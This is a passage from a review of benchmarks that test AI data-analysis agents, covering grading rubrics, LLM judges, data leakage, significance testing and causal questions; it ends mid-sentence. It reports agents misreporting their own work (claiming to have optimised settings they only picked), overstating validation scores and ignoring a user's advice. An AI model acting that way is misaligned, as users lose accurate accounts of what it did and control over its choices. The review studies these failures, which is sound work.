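The agent submits a list of variables, a function that transforms the data and a function that fits the model. GPT-4o judges whether two descriptions of a variable mean the same thing, such as "player physicality" and "how physically imposing the player is". It also splits the agent's transformation code into steps, and the grader uses these to work out how each column depends on the others. A transformation matches if it produces the same column values as an expert's or follows roughly the same steps. An agent that makes a mistake at the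 end therefore keeps the credit for its earlier steps. An answer check would not give the first kidney-stone agent that credit. Two of the researchers reviewed 615 of GPT-4o's outputs and found that 92% to 97% were right, depending on the task.

The final score is an F1 that combines precision and coverage. Precision is the average share of an agent's choices that match an expert's, and coverage is the share of the experts' choices that the agent makes at least once in ten runs. An agent with 60% precision and 20% coverage would score 30%.

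The best result in 2024 was 44.8%, from GPT-4o working in a notebook. When GPT-4o wrote a whole analysis in one go, its code ran 96% of the time. But none of the AI models covered even 13% of the experts' statistical models or 27% of their transformations. Most wrote basic analyses, though they covered more when they could explore the data first. All these AI models are more than two years old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

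Rewarding coverage is also debatable. An agent that chose the same excellent analysis ten times would score poorly on it. That makes sense for a researcher who wants to see the range of defensible answers, but not for a manager who wants one good answer. Under the precision measure, a sound choice counts as a mistake if none of the experts thought of it. BLADE also doesn't test whether the agent interprets its results correctly, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

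### Giving the agent a plan to follow

A benchmark can avoid judging plans by supplying one. *DARE-bench* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in 119 of its 352 test tasks. The instructions tell the agent how to prepare the data, train a model and make predictions. A reference program follows the same instructions with a fixed random seed, and the agent passes only if its predictions match the program's exactly. The true values are not used in grading, so an agent that departs from the instructions fails even if its predictions are more accurate.

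Before the agent starts, the researchers corrupt about a fifth of the training data with impossible numbers and unexpected categories. Suppose the instructions are to delete rows with an age outside 0–120 and then fill in missing ages with the median. The ages are 20, 30, 40, 999 and one missing value. An agent that does the steps in order fills in the missing age with 30, while one that fills it in before deleting rows uses 35. A model trained on the second version will often make at least one different prediction, which is enough for the agent to fail.

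This works because data analysis is unusually reproducible, and because an agent is unlikely to match a long column of predictions by luck. But an agent can skip a step and pass if the step happened not to affect any prediction. A failure also doesn't reveal which step went wrong, or whether the agent misunderstood the instructions at all. Shu and colleagues ran o4-mini with different limits on the number of turns and on how long its code could run:

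| Limits | Following instructions: classification | Following instructions: regression | Free choice of method: classification | Free choice of method: regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 turns, 300 seconds | 37.2 | 29.7 | 55.4 | 51.7 |
| 5 turns, 200 seconds | 67.6 | 53.6 | 57.9 | 57.6 |
| 15 turns, 100 seconds | 76.8 | 66.7 | 65.9 | 62.4 |

The instruction-following scores more than doubled, while the scores for freely chosen methods rose by about ten points. With three turns, the agent probably had too few chances to fix its errors, and an unfinished procedure gets no credit. So the low scores in the first row may have had little to do with the model's willingness or ability to follow a plan.

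### Guidance that arrives during the analysis

Analysts rarely write out a complete plan in advance. They might decide which values count as outliers only after seeing a chart. *IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) imitates this with a simulated user, played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The user has a script, based on a recent Kaggle notebook, that contains a goal and 6 to 10 of the notebook author's decisions. The user passes these on gradually and answers the agent's questions. The agent then submits a file of predictions and succeeds if they score at least as well as the notebook's.

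Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each succeeded on 10 of the 25 tasks. With so few tasks, this 40% success rate has a 95% margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

Agents with equal scores behaved very differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 5.3 turns with the user and often acted without waiting for instructions. In one task, the user advised it to compress two sets of text features separately before combining them, but it dismissed the advice and submitted predictions from an earlier model. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 18.2 turns and asked for approval so often that it sometimes reached the 30-turn limit. Some agents also misreported their work. For example, Claude said it had optimised settings that it had simply picked.

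The success rule measures only indirectly whether an agent follows the user's guidance. An agent can ignore the user and still pass if its predictions are good, or follow every instruction and fail because it scores just below the notebook. The transcripts that Li and colleagues describe are more useful for judging this than the percentages.

### Asking when a request is unclear

An agent can also notice that it needs guidance and ask for it. *PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 306 data-preparation tasks. In the paper's example, a conference's registration table contains "Jagadish" with a fee of 200 and, two days later, "JAGADISH" with a fee of 250. The request is for the average fee per quarter and subject track but doesn't mention duplicates. Keeping only the later record gives an average of 250 for that track, while keeping both gives 225.

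Each task has a list of such ambiguities and their intended resolutions. The agent can question a simulated user, which answers from the list but refuses to reveal the solution. It can ask up to 2.5 times as many questions as there are ambiguities, rounded up. Its questions are again scored by F1, where precision is the share of questions that resolve a listed ambiguity and recall is the share of listed ambiguities resolved. An agent that asks six questions and resolves three of four ambiguities has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.60.

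After asking its questions, the agent writes the code, and a grader compares the resulting tables with the reference. The last column shows how often the same model succeeded when it received a rewritten request without the ambiguities:

| Model | F1 for asking | Correct after asking | Correct with a clear request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 51.4 | 54.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 53.3% | 74.8% |
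| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.3 | 52.0% | 70.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 45.9 | 49.7% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.6 | 16.7% | 39.5% |

With the original request and no questions, GPT-5.1-Codex succeeded about 30% of the time. Asking questions therefore recovered a little under half of the drop in success rate caused by the ambiguities. Its 85.3% may be slightly too high, because GPT-5.1 rewrote the requests and GPT-5.1-Codex tested whether the new versions were clear enough. Xu and colleagues accept that this could favour models from the same family.

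Asking more questions didn't necessarily help. DevStral 2 used over 95% of its question allowance and gained 20 points, while GPT-5.1-Codex used about 60% and gained 25. Agents were worst at asking how to match two tables, apparently because they assumed their own reading was the intended one. Nearly half of the ambiguities concerned rules with gaps or overlaps. For example, if shipping costs \$5 for fragile items and \$3 for orders of \$100 or more, it's unclear what to charge for a fragile item worth \$150.

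The F1 score is a little harsh, because a sensible question that isn't on the list gets an answer but lowers precision. PrepBench also doesn't reward an agent for stating its assumption. An agent that kept both of Jagadish's records and said so would fail, although the user could easily spot the choice and correct it.

### One rubric, two graders

When the agent is free to choose its plan, graders often award points from a rubric. Suppose an agent proposes this plan for the kidney-stone question: count the small and large stones in each treatment group, compare success rates within each size, average the rates over the stone sizes of all 700 patients, and report the treatment with the higher average. Two graders might score it like this:

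| Criterion | Points available | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses an outcome that fits the question | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Checks whether the groups are comparable | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Deals with differences between the groups | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Plans to report the uncertainty | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Grader 2 takes off a point because "works better" could include complications, which the plan doesn't mention. She takes off another because the groups may differ in ways the file doesn't record, such as the surgeon's experience. Grader 1 thinks it's unfair to penalise an agent for data it never had. Both positions are reasonable, but with a pass mark of 7, one grader passes the plan and the other fails it.

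The graders would agree more if the third criterion were more specific, such as "adjusts for stone size (2 points) and names a possible difference that the file doesn't record (1 point)". But with that wording, the rubric's author sides with Grader 2. High agreement between graders shows that a rubric is clear, but its criteria can still be the wrong ones.

### A language model as the grader

*DSAEval* (2026) applies one general rubric to 641 problems, mostly from Kaggle notebooks and textbooks. LLM judges read the agent's code and report alongside a reference solution, which they are supposed to treat as only one possible approach. They give marks out of 10 for reasoning, code and results, and the overall score is

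$$S = 0.3\,S_{\text{reasoning}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{code}} + 0.4\,S_{\text{result}}$$

The average can hide a bad plan. An analysis that gets a 2 for reasoning, a score the rubric reserves for fundamental errors, still scores 6.9 overall if its code and results each get a 9.

In one task, agents had to clean social-media posts, partly by reducing words to their stems, and then use a standard scoring tool to rate how positive each post was. The reference solution rated the cleaned text and found that 47.8% of posts were positive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the original text and got 63.7%. An exact-match grader would have failed this answer, but the judge accepted the difference in method and gave it scores of 8, 8 and 7.

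The reference solution rated "Just finished an amazing workout!" as neutral because its text cleaning had turned "amazing" into "amaz", which the sentiment tool doesn't recognise. Claude's method was almost certainly better, but the judge's main concern was that the two results differed.

The judge made a worse mistake on a forecasting task. Agents had to fit a model to the first 5,000 readings from a wind turbine, forecast the next 15, and compare the forecasts with readings 1000 to 1014. Those readings are part of the training data, so the comparison makes no sense, but the judge missed this. It gave MiMo-V2-Flash 2 out of 10 for its results, largely because the agent's errors were much bigger than the reference solution's. It also wrote that the agent had reported figures its code hadn't produced, and then wrote that the code had calculated them correctly.

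The researchers compared three judge models' scores with human ratings and kept two. They dropped the third, Doubao-Seed-1.8, because it gave high marks to nearly everything. The paper is inconsistent about the identity of one of the remaining judges. One passage names GPT-5.1 and says that none of the judges was among the agents tested. Other passages name GPT-5.2, which came third in the benchmark and so would have been scoring its own work.

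### How often judges agree with people

*Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks* (Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on an agent that Adobe uses to set up predictive models. The agent has to work out what to predict and which datasets to use, so much of its answer is a plan. The judge splits the answer and a reference into small factual claims and counts how many match. In September 2026, the team published a comparison with three human experts on 55 test cases, 53 of them usable.

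The paper reports a precision of 0.568, a recall of 1.000 and a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.427. Only one set of counts fits all three:

| | Experts: positive | Experts: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: positive | 25 | 19 |
| Judge: negative | 0 | 9 |

The experts shared 25 of the judge's 44 positive verdicts (precision), and the judge gave all 25 of theirs (recall). The MCC uses all four cells:

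$$\text{MCC} = \frac{25 \times 9 - 19 \times 0}{\sqrt{44 \times 25 \times 28 \times 9}} = 0.427$$

The judge agreed with the experts in 34 of 53 cases (64%). Its perfect recall proves little, since a judge that called every case positive would have it too. The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for guessing and −1 for complete disagreement.

The paper doesn't specify whether "positive" means pass or fail. If it means pass, the judge approved 19 of the 28 answers that the experts rejected, which would make it a poor safeguard. If it means fail, the judge never approved a bad answer but rejected 19 of 28 good ones. The experts agreed closely with one another, so disagreement among them probably doesn't explain the judge's errors.

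The paper's main result is that computing the reference with code improved the MCC by 29% over describing it in words, which amounts to 34 correct verdicts instead of 33. Having a reference at all made a much larger difference. Without one, the judge devised its own criteria, relying on checks that the agent's own instructions contained, and agreed with the experts in only 17 cases.

Judges can be more reliable at ranking agents than at grading single answers, because some of their errors cancel out over many tasks. In *DAComp* (2025), which grades data agents with detailed rubrics, most of the judge models tested put the agents in the same order. This agreement is some evidence that the ranking is right, although judges with a shared bias would also agree.

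### What judges and people prefer

Researchers worry about several biases in LLM judges, including a preference for whichever answer comes first, for longer or better-presented answers, and for work by the judge's own model. In one of Adobe's cases, the agent chose the wrong datasets and the wrong definition of a loan default, and failed to warn that one column would reveal the outcome. The judge gave it 2.1 out of 9 for accuracy, 8.5 for tone, 8.0 for clarity and 5.1 overall. Reporting accuracy separately would prevent high scores for tone and clarity from offsetting a bad plan. However, the claim count would still give the missing warning no more weight than a missing dataset name.

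Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the agent and the judge in that study. Tamhane and colleagues reply that checking small claims against an external reference leaves little room for favouritism, though they agree that someone should repeat the test with a different judge. Their argument is plausible for claims about which dataset to use, but less so for judgements of tone or clarity.

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares people's preferences with those of LLM judges. Users submit their own data and vote for one of two complete analyses. The site hides the models' names and randomizes the order of the analyses, so a preference for the first answer doesn't consistently help one model. The researchers collected 2,038 votes, then gave 500 of the pairs to three LLM judges.

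On these tasks, people chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the model judges did on average, and the report with more pages 11.3% more often. The judges more often chose the analysis with more tool calls and generated files, and in their explanations they gave more weight to validation, consistent numbers and statistical support.

The judges' reasons sound closer to what a statistician would look for, but an agent can make many tool calls because it is careful or because its code keeps failing. The users knew what they wanted from their data, though many may not have been able to check the method. Low agreement between the two groups doesn't show which was better at recognising a sound plan. Testing that would require pairs of analyses in which experts had already identified the flawed one.

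## Statistical validity: leakage, significance tests and causal claims

Experts can reasonably disagree about which plan is best, but some analyses break rules that statisticians agree on. An analyst might test a model on data used to build it, or use a significance test whose assumptions don't hold. The code runs normally despite these mistakes, so researchers have begun to design benchmarks that test for them.

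### Choosing features on all the data

Data leakage means building a predictive model with information that would not be available when the model makes real predictions. It differs from contamination, which concerns the language model's own training data. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) also uses the term for a third problem, in which an agent finds a competition's winning solutions while working on the task.

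Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation* gives a classic example of leakage, citing the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman. An analyst has 1,000 gene measurements for each of 200 people and wants to predict who has cancer. The analyst uses everyone's data to pick the 20 genes most strongly linked to cancer, then runs ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the people into ten groups and tests a model on each group after fitting it to the other nine. Information about each test group leaks into the model because that group's data helped to choose the genes, even though it was left out of the fitting.

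The effect is easiest to see with random labels. Suppose a coin toss decides who counts as having cancer, so that any model will be wrong about 50% of the time on new people. Among 1,000 genes, some will still match the coin tosses fairly well by chance, and they will match them in the test groups too. Take a simple model that adds up the $k$ chosen measurements, after putting them on a common scale and reversing those with a negative correlation. If the average strength of the chosen correlations is $\bar{r}$, the cross-validated error is roughly

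$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{k}\,\bar{r}}{\sqrt{1-\bar{r}^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. Course slides from the University of Michigan start with 5,000 predictors and only 50 samples, which makes the problem much worse. If the analyst keeps the top 2% of predictors in each case, the formula gives:

| | 200 people, 1,000 genes | 50 people, 5,000 genes |
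|---|---|---|
| Genes kept | 20 | 100 |
| Average correlation with the coin tosses | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Estimated error | About 20% | Under 0.1% |
| True error | 50% | 50% |

The remedy is to choose the genes again in each round, using only the nine groups that the model is fitted to. In Python's scikit-learn library, the wrong and right versions look like this:

```python
# wrong: the selection uses everyone's labels
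X20 = SelectKBest(k=20).fit_transform(X, y)
cross_val_score(LogisticRegression(), X20, y, cv=10)

# right: each round makes its own selection
model = make_pipeline(SelectKBest(k=20), LogisticRegression())
cross_val_score(model, X, y, cv=10)
```

Both versions run without a warning. With random labels, only the second gives an error of about 50%.

An agent that builds predictive models usually tries several and keeps the one with the best validation score. If one model has a leak, that model will probably score best, so the agent will tend to choose it without intending to cheat. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reported that two open-source systems for automated research used test data during training. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which covers 100 research tasks, found circular validation or reliance on shortcuts in 69.0% of analyses.

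A hidden test set removes the benefit of this kind of leak. Genes chosen to match one set of coin-toss labels will do no better than chance on people whose labels the agent never had. This works only if the agent does not score itself. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a separate evaluation agent computes the score on held-out data with a standard program, and an auditing agent checks the trajectory for signs of gaming.

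### How much different leaks add

Leaks vary a great deal in how much they inflate a score. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, compared five common ones on eight datasets, using three kinds of model and five random splits of each dataset. Each of the 600 comparisons paired a leaky analysis with a correct one on the same split. The rise in ROC-AUC is in percentage points:

| Mistake | Average rise | 95% interval |
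|---|---|---|
| Replacing categories with their average outcome in all the data | 2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |
| Choosing features on all the data | 1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training data | 1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Rescaling columns using all the data | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |

The first three mistakes expose the model to the test outcomes, while the last two expose it only to the other columns. Sharma tested the first, known as target encoding, with a made-up category unrelated to the outcome. If a category contains two rows, half of each row's new value comes from its own outcome, so that value partly reveals the outcome to the model. The leak added 5.87 points to the score of a logistic regression with about two rows per category, but only 0.61 with fifty.

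Choosing features on all the data raised the score far less here than in the coin-toss example. Sharma's datasets had real patterns, and he added only 150 to 300 random columns, not thousands. On four of the eight datasets, the correct analysis already scored above 0.98 out of 1, which left little room for a rise.

The averages therefore can't be used as a standard correction for a leaky score. Target encoding added 9.79 points on a survey about extramarital affairs, where the correct score was 0.70. The increase also depends on the type of model. Copied test rows added 2.55 points for random forests, which can memorise single rows, and 0.65 for logistic regression.

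### Validation days picked at random

Sharma split his data at random, which is unsafe when the rows are in time order. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, found agents making this mistake. They gave four Claude models 178 features of futures contracts on each trading day, but hid the dates and contract names so that the models couldn't rely on what they knew of market history. The models had to predict how the contracts would rank by volatility-adjusted return over roughly the next 20 trading days.

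The true score was the rank correlation between an agent's predictions and the outcomes over four later years, which the agent never saw. Typical true scores were a little over 0.1. Agents also reported their model's score on validation data they had set aside. In 39 of the 162 valid runs with a reported score, that score exceeded the true score by more than 0.2.

The way an agent chose its validation days accounts for most of these claims. In 28 runs, the agent held out random days, and in 26 of those it claimed a score more than 0.2 above the true one. In another 115 runs, the agent kept the days in order, and the median claim was 0.009 below the true score. Only three of those 115 runs, all by Haiku 4.5, had large overclaims.

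Holding out random days causes leakage because neighbouring days have almost the same outcome. The outcome for day $t$ uses the returns from day $t+2$ to day $t+21$, and the outcome for the next day uses those from $t+3$ to $t+22$, so the two share 19 of their 20 daily returns. If an agent holds out a random fifth of the days, the chance that both neighbours of a held-out day are also held out is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of held-out days are next to a training day with nearly the same features and outcome. The usual remedy is to validate on a later period and leave a gap longer than the 20-day return between the training and validation data.

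Several Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 agents noticed the leak and changed their split. On seven of the prompts, Sonnet 5.5 held out random days in 18 of its 35 runs, Opus in five and Fable in none. When the prompt specified how to validate and required a gap, no claim was more than 0.049 too high.

Because the later years were hidden, overclaiming did not improve an agent's rank in the study. A user without hidden data to test against would have to rely on the agent's claim.

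Even a clean validation set can mislead if it covers an unusual period. In another part of the study, agents could test their models on a practice year before staking virtual money on predictions for the four later years. The practice year happened to run against the usual patterns. Eight agents reversed their predictions to fit it, including five whose own held-out data contradicted the reversal. Of the 25 stakes on reversed predictions, 24 lost money, compared with 16 of the other 714. All the runs share one market history, so the study can't show how often a practice year would be this misleading.

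### Clinical variables from after the prediction

One Haiku run in the financial study made a different mistake by using other outcome columns as features. Those columns were blank in the later data, and the run's score fell to 0.017. The hidden test exposed the leak because the organisers had left out values that an agent wouldn't have in real use.

Many test sets include information that wouldn't be available when the model is used. Suppose a hospital wants to predict on admission which patients will die during their stay. A file of past patients may have a column for length of stay, which the hospital fills in at discharge. If the hidden test set has the same column, a model that relies on it will do well on the test but won't work at admission, when the length of stay is still unknown.

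Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, test whether agents choose such variables. Their tasks are all about predicting death in hospital. The tempting variables include length of stay, procedures, and complications that developed after admission. A variable $j$ recorded at time $t_j$ is allowed only if it exists by the time of the prediction:

$$A_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_j \le t_{\text{pred}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

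A variable computed from others is allowed only if all of those variables are allowed. A "risk score" that combines age with length of stay therefore fails, and so does any computed variable whose sources the agent doesn't declare.

In the main experiment, agents worked on simulated hospital records. One instruction was to maximise ROC-AUC, with no mention of when the prediction would be made. The other also told the agent to predict at admission and use no later information. Each model had ten runs with each instruction, and these are the numbers that used a forbidden variable:

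| Model | Tested in 2026 | No prediction time given | Told to predict at admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | August | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | August | 10 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 10 | 0 |

A Claude Fable 5.1 agent avoided the leak with both instructions. The August results are weaker evidence because the full records of those runs are unavailable. Ten runs is also a small sample, and zero leaks in ten is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 31%.

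It is debatable whether the newer models made a mistake when no one had told them the prediction time. Bao and colleagues attribute the result to an incomplete objective. But a good medical statistician would ask when doctors planned to use the predictive model, or at least state an assumption. In all twenty runs, the two newer models chose variables that would make the predictive model useless at admission.

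The same thing happens without a language model. A simple program that repeatedly adds whichever variable most improves the validation score chose every forbidden variable in all ten runs, usually adding the first by the third step.

ROC-AUC also understates how much the leak matters. On MIMIC-IV, a set of real records with 430,731 admissions and a 2% death rate, the leaking variables raised ROC-AUC by 0.07 and the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.38. The second measure depends on precision, which here is the share of flagged patients who die.

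When deaths are rare, precision can change much more than ROC-AUC. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients die. One model flags 10 of those 20 along with 30 survivors, and another flags the same 10 with 2 survivors. Precision is 25% for the first model and 83% for the second. ROC-AUC changes less because it depends on the share of survivors flagged, which falls only from 3.1% to 0.2%.

Checking for suspicious column names is an unreliable defence against leakage. When Bao and colleagues gave the leaking columns innocuous names, such as "severity index" for length of stay, a filter that used a list of forbidden names went from catching the leak in all ten runs to missing it in all ten. The check on recording times still caught it every time. However, that check doesn't verify the sources the agent declares, and independent clinicians haven't yet reviewed the labels that mark when each variable becomes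 available.

LeakBench also checks for problems other than leakage, such as overall scores that hide weaker performance at individual hospitals. On real records from 12 hospitals, one model had a ROC-AUC of 0.925 across all patients but only 0.866 at the worst hospital.

### Choosing a significance test

Many analyses end in a p-value instead of a prediction. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, is true. For it to be valid, small values must be as rare as they claim to be:

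$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha \quad \text{when the null hypothesis is true}$$

With the usual threshold of $\alpha = 0.05$, a valid test rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. This limit holds only if the test's assumptions fit the data and the analyst doesn't run several tests and report only the smallest p-value.

Suppose a study assigns 20 classrooms of 25 pupils to one of two teaching methods. Pupils in the same class have the same teacher, so their scores are slightly correlated (0.1). This makes the variance of the difference between the methods 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times as large as it would be for 500 unrelated pupils. An ordinary t-test on individual scores doesn't account for the classrooms, so its standard error is too small by a factor of 1.84. If the two methods are equally good, the test will give a p-value below 0.05 about 29% of the time. Comparing the 20 classroom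 averages would avoid the problem.

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a benchmark of 425 tasks that tests whether agents can make such choices. The tasks come from published papers and teaching materials in economics, biology and medicine. The agent receives a question and a dataset but no method. It writes and runs code in the statistical language R, then returns a p-value and a decision on whether to reject the null hypothesis. The reference answers come from running the original analysis. The 222 hard tasks need a specialised method or contain problems such as outliers.

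In one task, the agent must determine whether a tumour's mutation count is related to its purity, the share of the sample made up of cancer cells. A few outliers create a strong association in a linear regression, but the association disappears in a rank-based test. GPT-5.4 noticed the outliers, used linear regression anyway and reported a significant result.

Miao and colleagues score each answer in two ways. The Raw score requires only the right decision at the 0.05 level. The Strict score also requires the p-value to be close to the reference after both are converted to z-scores. The z-score for a p-value is the distance from the mean, in standard deviations, that a normally distributed value exceeds in either direction with that probability. The two must satisfy

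$$\left| z_{\text{agent}} - z_{\text{reference}} \right| < 0.5$$

Converting p-values to z-scores makes small p-values easier to compare. If the reference p-value is 0.001, an answer of 0.04 leads to the same decision, but the answer fails the Strict test because the z-scores are 3.29 and 2.05.

These are the average success rates for a single attempt. Fisher-R1 is the researchers' own model, which they trained from Qwen2.5-Coder:

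| Model | Easy, Raw | Easy, Strict | Hard, Raw | Hard, Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

The Raw scores on the hard tasks overstate the agents' ability, because there are only two possible decisions and random guessing would be right half the time. The Strict scores understate it, because an agent that chooses a defensible test other than the one the original researchers used may get a different p-value and fail.

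The model trained on 8,642 simulated tasks, first learning from examples by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then by trial and error. In the second stage, 90% of the reward was for a p-value close to the reference and 10% was for the right decision. Choosing a particular method earned no separate reward, since several may be acceptable.

Miao and colleagues see the results as evidence that training on verified statistical answers makes agents more reliable. The training clearly helped, but much of the improvement may have little to do with statistics, because the untrained model often failed before its statistical knowledge could matter. In one run of the smaller version on all 425 tasks, training raised Strict successes from 124 to 212. Operational failures fell from 185 to 36, while wrong choices of method fell only from 50 to 29.

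Gains were larger on some tests. Success on tasks that called for a rank correlation, as in the tumour example, rose from 7 of 55 to 42 of 55. The trained model still succeeded on only 23.1% of the tasks in which the researchers had added problems such as outliers to the data.

### Causal questions with known answers

A valid p-value can establish that two things are associated without showing that one causes the other, as with the kidney-stone treatments. Testing agents on causal questions is difficult because real observational data rarely come with a known causal answer. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, get around this by inventing the world that the data come from. They build each task in five steps:

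1. A program draws a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Some of the variables may be hidden from the agent.
2. A language model gives the variables realistic names and writes a story that describes the graph. A second check compares the story with the graph.
3. The program gives each variable an equation that computes it from its causes and random noise, then uses the equations to generate a table of data.
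4. In the harder versions, the program replaces some columns with several noisy measurements of them. The agent sees the true values for only a small sample of rows.
5. The program works out the correct answers from the graph and the equations.

The agent receives the story and the data. In one task, farmers decide whether to irrigate. A subsidy and soil permeability both affect that decision, and irrigation and permeability both affect erosion. The data have no column for permeability. The agent has to say which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion, or answer that the data can't identify the effect.

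A simplified version without the subsidy shows why more data wouldn't help. Suppose only farmers with permeable soil irrigate. The irrigated fields lose 3 tons of soil per hectare each year and the others lose 5. Two quite different worlds would give exactly these numbers:

| | Effect of irrigation | Effect of permeable soil | Irrigated fields | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | +1 ton | −3 tons | 5 + 1 − 3 = 3 | 5 |
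| World 2 | +2 tons | −4 tons | 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 | 5 |

Irrigation increases erosion in both worlds, even though the irrigated fields erode less. No amount of data on irrigation and erosion alone could show which world is real.

The analyst can use the subsidy in the full task as what economists call an instrument, because it changes some farmers' decisions without affecting erosion directly. But those farmers may not be typical, so estimating the average effect for all farmers requires a further assumption, such as that irrigation has the same effect everywhere. The rules of CausalDS don't allow that assumption, so the correct response is to abstain. The benchmark is strict here, since many economists would be willing to make the assumption and report an estimate. According to Leban and colleagues, the most common reasoning error was to claim, usually on the basis of an instrument, that the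 data could identify an effect when they couldn't.

The researchers tested 12 models three times on a realistic exam of 100 tasks and a harder one of 200. The pass rate in this table covers questions with a definite choice, including whether to abstain. The last column is the typical error of numerical answers, relative to a scale that depends on the task:

| Model | Pass rate, realistic exam | Pass rate, hard exam | Median error, hard exam |
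|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% | 0.155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 83.9% | 0.140 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% | 0.121 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% | 0.437 |

The realistic exam has only about 34 questions of this kind, so one question changes the pass rate by about three percentage points. Safety refusals also affected Claude Fable 5.1's results on that exam.

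Every model reconstructed the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. The models differed in how well they decided what the graph allowed and how well they estimated the effects. Some answered nearly every answerable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. GPT-6 Astra was best at deciding what the graph allowed but came fourth overall on the hard exam because the ranges it gave around its estimates were poor. Every model did worst on these ranges, which were supposed to contain the true effect 95% of the time but did so less often. In three quarters of the misses, the range was in about the right place but too narrow.

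CausalDS tests whether an agent can reason correctly from a description of how the data arose. Analysts rarely have one in practice. If no one has written down that soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, an analyst who doesn't think of it will draw the wrong causal graph before using any of the skills CausalDS tests. High scores therefore don't show that an agent would notice a missing cause in real data.

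### Stopping when a check fails

Sometimes an analyst should stop before the main analysis. Suppose a factory wants to know whether bolt width varies between machines. An engineer first checks the gauge by measuring the same bolts several times. If much of the variation comes from the gauge, the comparison between machines is unreliable, however well the engineer does it.

Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, turned such checks into a test for agents. The name comes from the stages of a quality-control method: define, measure, analyse, improve and control. The benchmark's 97 tasks come from 15 industrial cases, each with several points at which the agent has to use one result to decide on the next step. For the gauge, the rule is

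$$\text{go if } SV \le 0.30 \text{ and } ndc \ge 5$$

where $SV$ is the gauge's contribution to the observed variation and $ndc$ is the number of size categories that the gauge can tell apart.

At 40 of these decision points, the researchers made two versions of the data with opposite results. In one version, the gauge passes and the agent should continue (a go decision). In the other, the gauge fails and the agent should stop or do something else (a no-go decision). An agent that always continued, or always stopped, would be right on only one version in each pair.

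Across 13 models, agents took the right route on 92% of the go decisions and 19% of the no-go decisions. No model got both the go and no-go versions right at more than 7 of the 40 decision points. In 272 no-go decisions, the agent reported the right value for the check, but it still took the wrong route in 201 of them. In 174 of those 201, the failing value appeared in the agent's records before the analysis it ruled out.

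The most common example involved capability indices, which show how comfortably a process stays within its specified limits. They make sense only if the process is stable. In 18 of the tasks the process was unstable, but the agents calculated the indices anyway in 216 of the 234 attempts at those tasks.

The automatic score is strict, because it counts any forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report or warns against using it. Some engineers would see no harm in calculating a number and then discarding it. Peng and colleagues therefore asked certified quality-control experts to judge the reports from 60 decisions by 11 of the models, without knowing the automatic verdicts:

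| | Right by the route score | Right by expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No-go decisions | 17% | 50% |
| Go decisions | 90% | 75% |

Of the 32 no-go decisions in this sample that the route score counted as wrong, 17 led to a report that stated a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action based on one. In the other 15, the agent withheld the invalid result or used an alternative that the experts accepted. The gap between go and no-go decisions shrinks from 73 points to 25 when the experts' judgments are used instead, so the route score overstates the problem for someone who reads only the report.

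Even by the experts' estimate, reports acted on invalid evidence in 47% of no-go decisions (interval 31% to 61%). The experts also found fault with some reports that had followed the right route on go decisions. However, they agreed with the benchmark's labels less often on go decisions, confirming 16 of 20, compared with 39 of 40 for no-go decisions.

The agents might have continued because they thought they had to finish the task. To test this, Peng and colleagues added an instruction that a justified stop would count as completing it and that invalid work would earn nothing. The effect varied widely:

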